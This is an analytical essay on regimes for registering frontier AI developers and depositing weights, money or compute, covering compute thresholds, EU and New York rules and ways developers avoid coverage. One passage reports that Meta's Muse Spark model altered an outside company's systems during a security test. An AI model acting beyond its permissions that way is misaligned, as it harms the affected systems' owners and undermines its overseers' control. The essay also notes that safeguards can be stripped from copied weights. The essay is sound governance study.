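# Registration and deposit regimes for frontier AI compute and model weights

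## What registration and deposits are, and what each can achieve

Registration and deposit regimes are rules for overseeing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under a registration regime, developers or the owners of large computing facilities give a public authority specified information, such as who they are, what they are training and how many chips they run. Under a deposit regime, the developer gives up sole control of something valuable, usually a copy of a model, a sum of money or some of its computers. A custodian then inspects, returns or keeps it under conditions set in advance. Registration, or something close to it, is already law in several places, while deposits exist mostly as proposals and economic models.

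### Chips, compute and weights

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software running on thousands of specialised chips takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens, compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make later guesses slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model or turn it into something else with further training.

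A rule of thumb connects these quantities:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six in the formula comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. In designs that use only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count. The formula also ignores some operations that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

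An outsider can calculate the same quantity from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of peak speed the chips actually achieve. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Language-model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak. At 40 per cent, that cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for a leading model. They recommend the hardware method to regulators partly because a cloud company can confirm chips and hours without learning anything about the model's design, whereas developers tend to treat parameter and token counts as trade secrets. However, nobody can tell from chip records alone which of the work on those machines was training.

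Compute can be counted, mostly for physical reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make it practical to regulate. First, large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and by July 2024 xAI had a cluster of 100,000. Second, whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from using it. Third, a chip's speed can be measured. Fourth, a handful of firms control key steps in making advanced chips, so an authority has few places to start counting. These properties don't reveal what a given data centre is computing, so an authority still needs the owner or the customer to report that.

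Weights have almost none of these properties. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users had posted them on several websites within about a week. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, so finding the data centre that trained the model no longer establishes where it is. The developer's precautions may not carry over to a copy either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are built into the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. An authority that wants to count models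 therefore has its best chance before and during training.

### What the authority knows, holds and can stop

Writers on AI policy use "registration", "notification" and "licensing" loosely, and a law's title is a poor guide to what it does. It is more reliable to classify these instruments by what the authority learns, what it holds, and what it can stop as a result.

| Instrument | What the authority knows | What it holds | What it can stop |
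|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | That a stated event has happened or soon will | A message | Nothing |
| Registration | Specified facts, kept current | A file | Use of unregistered models, if the law bans it |
| Licence | Whatever the applicant has to show | An application | Training or release, before it begins |
| Weight deposit | Which exact model exists; with a full copy, also what it can do | A fingerprint, a copy or a key | Release, but only if it holds the key |
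| Financial deposit | Nothing new | Money | Nothing directly; a breach costs the developer money |
| Deposit of compute | How the developer uses those chips, if someone meters them | Control over part of the developer's chips | Other uses of those chips |

Notification is a one-off duty triggered by a specific event. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Registration creates a standing entry that must be kept up to date. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Neither notification nor registration requires the developer to wait for a response.

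Under a licensing regime, a developer must wait for permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a strong form of licensing, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would need authorisation before starting it, and would then have to pass agreed experiments before it could legally deploy the model.

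Registration is closer to licensing than it looks in the table. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, propose making it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model and punishing deceptive filings with at least de-registration. Together, these rules would let the authority take a registered model off the market, so it could in effect revoke a licence, though not refuse one. US securities law has a similar feature. Anderljung and colleagues note that when the Securities and Exchange Commission revokes a company's registration, public trading in its stock effectively ends. A designer who wants a register without a licence therefore has to consider the grounds for removal as carefully as the conditions of entry.

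### Weights, money and compute as deposits

A weight deposit can be either a fingerprint, which is a short value computed from the weights, or a full copy of them. The custodian can use a fingerprint only to check whether a given model is the one the developer declared. A full copy also lets the custodian run and test the model, but it creates a second place from which the model could be stolen. Neither arrangement prevents the developer from releasing its own copy.

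*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips would encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model inside authorised environments, but the weights would be unusable anywhere else until an oversight body granted a key. The scheme requires chips designed for this purpose. It also comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run, so the paper proposes pairing it with caps on compute or with licensing.

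A financial deposit is money or a bond that the developer loses, in whole or in part, if it breaks stated conditions. Its purpose is to make a breach more expensive, and it gives the authority no information about any model.

Deposits of compute are the least familiar of these. A rule or pledge assigns a fraction of the developer's compute, called the reserved compute share, to a fixed use such as safety research. This is only a promise if the developer keeps full control of those chips, and it becomes a deposit when a custodian can restrict them to the assigned use. Unlike deposited money, deposited compute may still be of some use to its owner in the meantime.

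*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to back a promise of restraint. In escrow, an independent third party holds assets for the parties to a deal. The paper identifies three problems. A party that gets its assets back on a schedule can wait for them and then break its promise. The gains from powerful AI may far exceed any politically feasible deposit. And a state with powerful AI might steal the assets back. The paper is about states, but the first two problems apply to companies with little change. The third matters most where the custodian holds weights.

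### An information problem and a commitment problem

Registration and deposits address different problems. Registration addresses governments' lack of knowledge about who is building what. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative models. Registration also gives an authority someone to hold responsible, much as company registration provides an agent on whom a court can serve papers.

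One objection is that only scrupulous developers will register. Hadfield and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that a simple duty helps to reveal those who evade it, because buyers will ask for proof of registration if using an unregistered model is illegal. This is sensible for models on sale, but it does little about a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use. Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers use models internally before wide release and that thieves can take them at that stage. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, which leaves the same gap. Requiring registration before training would narrow it. This is feasible because a developer that has settled on a model's size and training data can estimate the compute in advance with the formula above.

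Even a complete register contains only what developers report. Chip records from a cloud provider are one way to check a filing. A fingerprint of the weights is another, because it ties the filing to one exact model, so a developer that registers one set of weights and deploys a different one leaves evidence.

The other complaint is that a developer can break a promise with little penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that most lacked clear, binding commitments to halt development if their safety measures proved insufficient. On that item the best four scored 50 per cent and the other eight 25 per cent or less. Anthropic, one of the best four, had committed to pause training of more capable models. Two months later Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*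 (February 2026), that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. This may have hurt its reputation, but it had no deposit to lose. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary too.

Registration alone does little to deter violations, since a developer can file an accurate entry and then break the rules. A financial deposit does deter them, provided the authority can detect them. Suppose a developer stands to gain $100 million by breaking a rule, and the authority has a one-in-four chance of detecting it. If the developer cares only about money, a deposit of less than $400 million will not deter it. If the chance of detection doubles, the break-even deposit falls to $200 million. The main reason to treat the two tools as parts of one regime is that a register can reduce the deposit needed by making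 detection more likely.

A licence addresses both problems because the authority can demand information and refuse permission. Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing, which is meant to prevent breaches, with supervisory enforcement, which penalises them afterwards. But the authority has to know what a safe model looks like before it can grant a licence.

### From the 2023 proposals to law

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged US senators to create an agency that would license the development of advanced AI. Senator Lindsey Graham backed the idea at the same hearing. The registry proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published that July, was much more limited. Developers of models near or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 would confidentially disclose size, training methods, training data and known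 capabilities. Licensing could follow if it proved necessary. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included both registration and licensing.

A registry looked more feasible than licensing. Toner and Fist reported on workshops that two Washington research centres held that summer with participants from academia, civil society and industry. They judged that measures to improve the government's visibility into AI, including a registry, were ready to implement. They judged that licences to train models were not, because risk-management practices were immature and agencies lacked expertise. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) were more critical of licensing. They thought it would take months if not years to set up and might consolidate the market among a few rich companies. They thought many of the same worries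 applied to registration, which also needs technical staff that governments lack, but they saw a use for a lightweight version alongside incident reporting.

Most legal requirements so far have been lighter than registration. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters to report those clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's notification duty has applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further and requires developers to register.

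Deposits have lagged behind registration. The 2023 registry proposal expressly left models and their training data with the developers. One likely reason is that a register needs an office and a form, while a deposit needs a custodian that can guard it, a rule for returning it, and a defensible figure for how much must be deposited.

A designer must first decide which developers, models and chips the regime covers, because every later duty depends on that list. The designer then decides which facts to register about developers, models, chips, data centres and cloud customers. Next come decisions about what developers must deposit, with whom, and how large a deposit of money or compute should be. Finally, the designer decides whether to rely on pledges or on law, which depends on how developers respond to the rules and to one another.

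## Deciding who and what is covered

A developer is usually covered once some measured quantity passes a threshold. The EU uses training compute, and the American state laws add company revenue. Other possible measures are research spending, the size of the model and its training data, and performance on capability tests. Each measure would cover a different set of developers, and some measures are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

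### The lines already in law

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced models and classifies it as posing "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

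Article 51 of the Act makes capability the legal test and uses compute only as a stand-in for it. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the number of users. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give the details of who is covered, with an annex on estimating compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

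New York's threshold is ten times higher. Under the RAISE Act, as it stands in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large frontier developers have to register. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in a database of AI legislation, contains the same two figures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's figures match California's because the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 aligned the two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*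 (2026).

Companies that only host, license or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. New York also exempts qualifying academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities, according to the National Law Review. The Act defines a "person" as an individual, company or non-governmental organisation, which appears to leave out government laboratories.

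### One model under two laws

By the formula from the previous section, training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU threshold and 60 per cent of New York's.

Suppose the developer then spends another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. New York's definition expressly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original run, so the model now exceeds New York's threshold too. If the law counted only the original run, the developer could have kept almost half of the training compute out of the total.

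New York's definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so the date of coverage depends on the developer's plans. A developer that planned the reinforcement learning stage from the beginning is a frontier developer from the first day of training, while one that decided on it six months later becomes one only then. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intention, which could make the starting date harder to establish there.

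The law is harder to apply if one company publishes the weights after the original run and an unrelated company downloads them and does the reinforcement learning. The finished model is a frontier model, because that definition adds the compute from both stages. But New York defines a frontier developer by the compute a person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company used 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the law covers the model but makes nobody responsible for it. A regulator could argue that the second company inherits the first company's compute, since the model's definition combines the two stages. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act and could settle the point before a case arises.

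Under EU rules, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, so a company that used 5 × 10^25 to modify it would take on all the systemic-risk obligations. A designer who expects developers to build on published weights needs some rule of this kind.

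### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic spent on one model | The cloud provider, from chips and hours | Ordinary models, once compute is cheap | Small models that reason at length; distilled models |
| Revenue | The company's size | Auditors and tax authorities | Large firms with no advanced model, if used alone | Well-funded laboratories with little to sell |
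| Research spending | The scale of a company's AI work | Auditors, if the law defines the spending | Heavy spenders with weak models | Cheap, efficient developers |
| Model size and data | Two of the inputs to compute | Anyone with the weights can count parameters; tokens are harder | Large models with little training | Small models with very long training |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | Testers with access to the finished model | Models prepared narrowly for the test | Models that nobody has tested well |

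California's law lists useful criteria for judging these triggers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering whether a developer can tell before training or deployment if it will be covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

Revenue does well on all of these, but it is a poor measure of danger. The state laws use it to spare smaller companies the heavier duties. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still not be a large frontier developer. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not take on the extra duties until the following January. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that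 models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

Training compute is predictable and a cloud company can confirm most of it, but it is hard to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several questions that a definition has to answer. Does the compute used to generate artificial training data count? If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the developer count the lost work? If a model continues to learn after release, is all of its later operation "training"? The EU Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data, while New York's definition doesn't mention it. Two developers with identical models could therefore correctly report different totals in the EU and New York.

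Parameter count or token count is a weak trigger on its own, because a developer can trade one against the other. A model with 50 billion parameters and 200 trillion tokens uses the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP as the one above, yet a threshold of 100 billion parameters would exclude it. The two counts are more useful for checking a compute filing.

Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it does worst on California's criteria. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also note that if a bad test result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. These are strong arguments against using capability as the only trigger for coverage. They are much weaker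 against the EU arrangement, in which a compute threshold covers most developers automatically and the authority can add a model below it on evidence of capability.

### A fixed line while compute grows

Counts of the models above the EU line are rough. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website on AI compliance, reported 12 "notable" models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 models. Both articles attribute their figures to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute. The word "notable" may explain part of the gap, but both figures are second-hand and neither is a safe basis for planning an office's workload. It is clearer that the number is rising. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the line within months.

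A count for a 10^26 threshold would be even harder to make from public information. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not say whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had passed it. They estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems, which roughly indicates how many developers a threshold near the frontier would cover.

A simple model shows why a fixed line takes in more developers over time. Suppose developer A's largest run uses ten times as much compute as B's, and B's ten times as much as C's. All three increase their compute fourfold each year. (The numbers are invented, but growth of this sort is what makes thresholds date.)

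| Year | A (FLOP) | B (FLOP) | C (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | A, B | A |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^26 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

By the third year both thresholds cover C, which still has only a hundredth of the leader's compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer passes any fixed threshold about 20 months after a rival with ten times its compute.

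Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to produce today and that the requirement halves every year. After one year, a developer can produce it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below New York's threshold. After four years it takes 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's as well. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are well behind the frontier while missing efficient ones that have the abilities that alarmed the legislature. Raising the threshold would exclude the models behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

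A threshold set relative to the leader, such as one-tenth of the largest run so far, would cover only A and B in every year of the table. But B would need to know A's compute to tell whether it was covered, and A probably treats that figure as a trade secret. An authority with a working register could publish the threshold each year without naming the developer whose run set it, though rivals might guess.

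Under a cost test, the amount of compute a developer can use without being covered rises automatically as hardware gets cheaper. The original version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute for the final training run cost more than $100 million at average market prices. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so the run reaches $100 million at roughly $1.44 per chip-hour. If prices fall below that, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations and remain uncovered. This keeps the list of covered models short, but it excludes the models that have become cheap to reproduce.

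The remaining option is to have someone update the threshold. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues suggested setting it above the models that already existed but low enough to cover the next generation. This only works if someone updates it for each new generation. The European Commission can do so through a delegated act, without a new law, but California's department can only send recommendations to the legislature.

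A regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on classifying models, including one on using a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*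 (2026). By April, Bertuzzi wrote, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. A designer who wants the threshold to change over time should probably write a date for each review into the law and specify what happens if the authority does nothing.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. In their sample text, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's work as a whole.

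They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that work because it happens after training. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also expected reinforcement learning to contribute more of a model's ability for less compute. New York's definition partly addresses these problems by counting reinforcement learning towards the total, but it doesn't count the compute a model uses when it answers.

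I think the more important part concerns risks that aren't tied to a single model, and it would still apply however well laws counted compute.

Rules that apply only to models above a set threshold do not easily cover several kinds of risk. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a developer that failed to protect it, then build its own model. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep models secure. Two models that are each fairly harmless might be dangerous in combination, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Dozens of small models, each trained with little compute, might together do what one large model can do.

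Company-based rules also avoid having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models, so a law requiring a filing for each new model must define how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, with an extra report before any major step. They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and the law often regulates the institution. They contrast it with drug regulation, which covers each product individually and deals with products that stay the same for years.

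One objection to a $1 billion spending threshold is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below it. A reply is that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for an established developer, but less so for a new one with a complicated set of investors.

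They find the other objection more worrying. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending test will miss the developers of those models. They reply that the leading companies would still need regulating for risks that arise first in their models, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

A company-based trigger can decide who must register, but each weight deposit contains one specific model, so the regime still has to define a model for deposits. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixture, in which training one large model brings the whole company into the regime. New York and California already come close to this. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, high revenue adds heavier duties, and some of those duties concern the company's governance and internal use of models. A designer could add research spending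 as an alternative trigger, which would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

### How developers avoid coverage, and what the remedies cost

The simplest way to avoid a regime is to stay just below its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to do this with compute thresholds, but they offer no data, and the laws are too new to have produced much. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour-law duties begin when a firm has 50 employees and economists have found a cluster of firms with 49. It is easier to hit a size target with a training run than with a workforce, so clustering might be more common in AI. But a developer that stops early may lose customers to a stronger model, which limits how far below its preferred size it will go.

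One remedy is to count planned and later training toward the threshold, as New York does. The authority then has to prove what the developer intended, perhaps from budgets and reservations of computing time. Another is a power to designate models below the threshold, as in the EU, but this leaves developers less sure whether they are covered. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers certainty, but date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. A clear threshold with a narrow power to designate models below it is a reasonable compromise, provided the authority has staff who can use the power.

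A more technical route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gets much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, one-twentieth of its main cost threshold. The definitions that take effect in January 2027 have no such clause. The omission is defensible because someone would have had to measure whether the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", as the clause required, and because the clause could have covered a small company that trained on another firm's outputs without knowing how much compute had gone into that firm's model. Limiting the clause to models that developers distil from their own covered models would make it easier to administer, but would miss outsiders who copy a rival's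 model through its public service.

Dividing the work among affiliates is easier to deal with. New York adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, and its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which could let the authority add up compute as well. This burdens small subsidiaries of large groups, which are treated as large developers. The test's reliance on control also leaves a gap, because a developer that depends on a rich investor's money and chips can remain outside the investor's group if the investor does not control it. The original bill also covered sales, by making a buyer that acquired all rights in a frontier model the responsible developer.

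The state laws cover models kept for internal use, which any regime that begins at release would miss. Under these laws, frontier status depends on training, and large developers must report on the risks of internal use. Developers may therefore have to deal with the authority over experiments they later abandon, and the authority relies on the developer's account of a model that no customer has seen.

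### Developers abroad and open weights

The state laws apply based on where a model is used, so a developer can't count on avoiding them by moving its headquarters. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, and the National Law Review notes that the location of the headquarters does not by itself determine coverage. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that any developer with users in California, New York or Illinois is covered, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

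A law that covers models offered in a particular market does not reach a foreign company that withdraws its model or never offers it there, and a company with no local staff or assets may ignore a penalty. The wide reach of state laws also creates a political problem within the US. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI. A federal law could override even a well-drafted state law.

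The three states' definitions don't exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. But the administration's voluntary federal safety review apparently leaves them out, MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models. He argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision and doesn't make a model's ordinary use any safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and it would be odd to exempt the newer model from review because of that plan.

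MacCarthy defends review and bans on the grounds that most people get the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and that American law can reach both. He is answering the usual objection that review is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards within minutes, and that a ban can't recall weights already copied around the world. He concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts and customers, and looks to cooperation with China to reach them.

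The objection is serious for a regime that tries to control what users do with a model, but it matters much less for registration. Publishing the weights doesn't hide the developer or the compute it used, and anyone can count the parameters and calculate a fingerprint. Exempting open models would therefore remove the models that are easiest to verify from the register. An open release does, however, let later developers build on the model without repeating the compute used to train it. Rules that cover open models therefore also need a test, like the EU's one-third test, for when someone who modifies the weights becomes responsible for the result.

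## Setting up a register of developers and models

A register needs a list of facts to collect, a deadline for each, a rule for keeping them current and an office to read them. New York's RAISE Act provides all four for a register of companies. Officials will learn from the filing who owns each large frontier developer and whom to contact there, but not which models the developer has trained.

### What New York requires

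The registration duty is in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law. The section bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of oversight costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. Nothing in the section allows DIGIT to refuse a complete statement, so a developer that files and pays can carry on without waiting for approval.

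The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- a first, second and third contact person, with their details.

On its statement, a private developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50 per cent or more. If an investor owns 20 per cent of a private laboratory that then floats on the stock market, the investor's name can disappear from the statement even if its influence over the company hasn't changed. Little information is lost, since US securities rules already require large shareholders of listed companies to disclose their holdings.

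Ownership matters because the Act adds together the revenue of companies under common control. But the listed items don't include the developer's affiliates, revenue or training compute, which determine whether it has to register. DIGIT can't tell from a statement whether the filer qualifies, and it receives no statement from a company that wrongly decides it doesn't qualify.

The three contacts may be the most useful part of the register, because they are responsible for answering inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, and officials can call them after an incident. Only large frontier developers register, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, so DIGIT could receive an urgent report from a company that isn't on its register.

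A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. Suppose a developer files on 1 January 2027 and trains three new frontier models over the next two years, while its owners, offices and contacts stay the same. On a plain reading, the new models don't change anything it reported, so its next statement is due in January 2029. It would have to file earlier if it gained a new majority owner, although the section doesn't specify how many days it would have to do so.

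DIGIT may be able to close this gap itself with a rule requiring the statement to include the name and training compute of each frontier model. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill also lets DIGIT make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A developer could argue that the legislature meant to limit the statement to the listed items, but the broad wording favours DIGIT, and the addition would be modest.

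### The portal, the bill and the penalties

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. A developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person using it may act for the company, and then submits the statement, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

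Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. Neither reports that they have done so, and the National Law Review's guide, from late November, doesn't name any registrant. The deadline had not yet passed, so this is no sign of resistance. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Because journalists and rivals usually know who is selling a frontier model, the list will be most useful for showing which companies haven't filed.

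Registrants pay for the system through assessments "in pro rata shares". The section doesn't specify the basis for the shares, which could be revenue, the number of models or an equal split among registrants. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a second-hand report that doesn't break the figure down by year. If DIGIT had to recover that amount in one year in equal shares, each developer would pay $1.04 million if there were ten, or $2.08 million if there were five. Each company that failed to register would raise the others' bills, which gives registrants a small reason to report it.

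Section 1428 sets the penalty for failing to register. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any assessments it owes. A developer that registered a year late would owe $365,000 plus the assessments. The much larger penalties that press reports usually cite, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, are separate. The Attorney General can seek them in court when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes certain false or misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework.

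The larger penalties might apply to registration too. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the Act requires a developer to send, and section 1428 allows its daily penalty to be added to any others. However, the National Law Review treats the two provisions as distinct, and a state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. The penalty clause in section 1428 also refers to a "large frontier model", which the Act never defines, so a developer could dispute the term's meaning at the hearing. The later discussion of deposits considers whether sums of this size would deter anyone.

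### What a model registry would add

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues proposed a register of models that would collect the technical facts New York's statement leaves out. Some of those facts reach the public or DIGIT through other parts of the RAISE Act.

| Information | New York's disclosure statement | Elsewhere under the RAISE Act | McKernon and colleagues' registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Names, offices, contacts, owners | Website and a way to reach the developer | Basic information |
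| Each model's existence | No | Public report when the developer releases it | Entry before release |
| Whether the weights are open | No | No specific field | Yes |
| Parameters and architecture | No | No | Yes, with architecture in outline |
| Training compute | No | No | Yes, including later training |
| Training data | No | No | Amount, type and origin |
| Hardware | No | No | General information |
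| Security of the weights | No | Described in a public framework | Description of standards |
| Test results | No | Summaries of risk assessments | Methods and results |
| Monitoring after release | No | Incident reports | Summary of methods |

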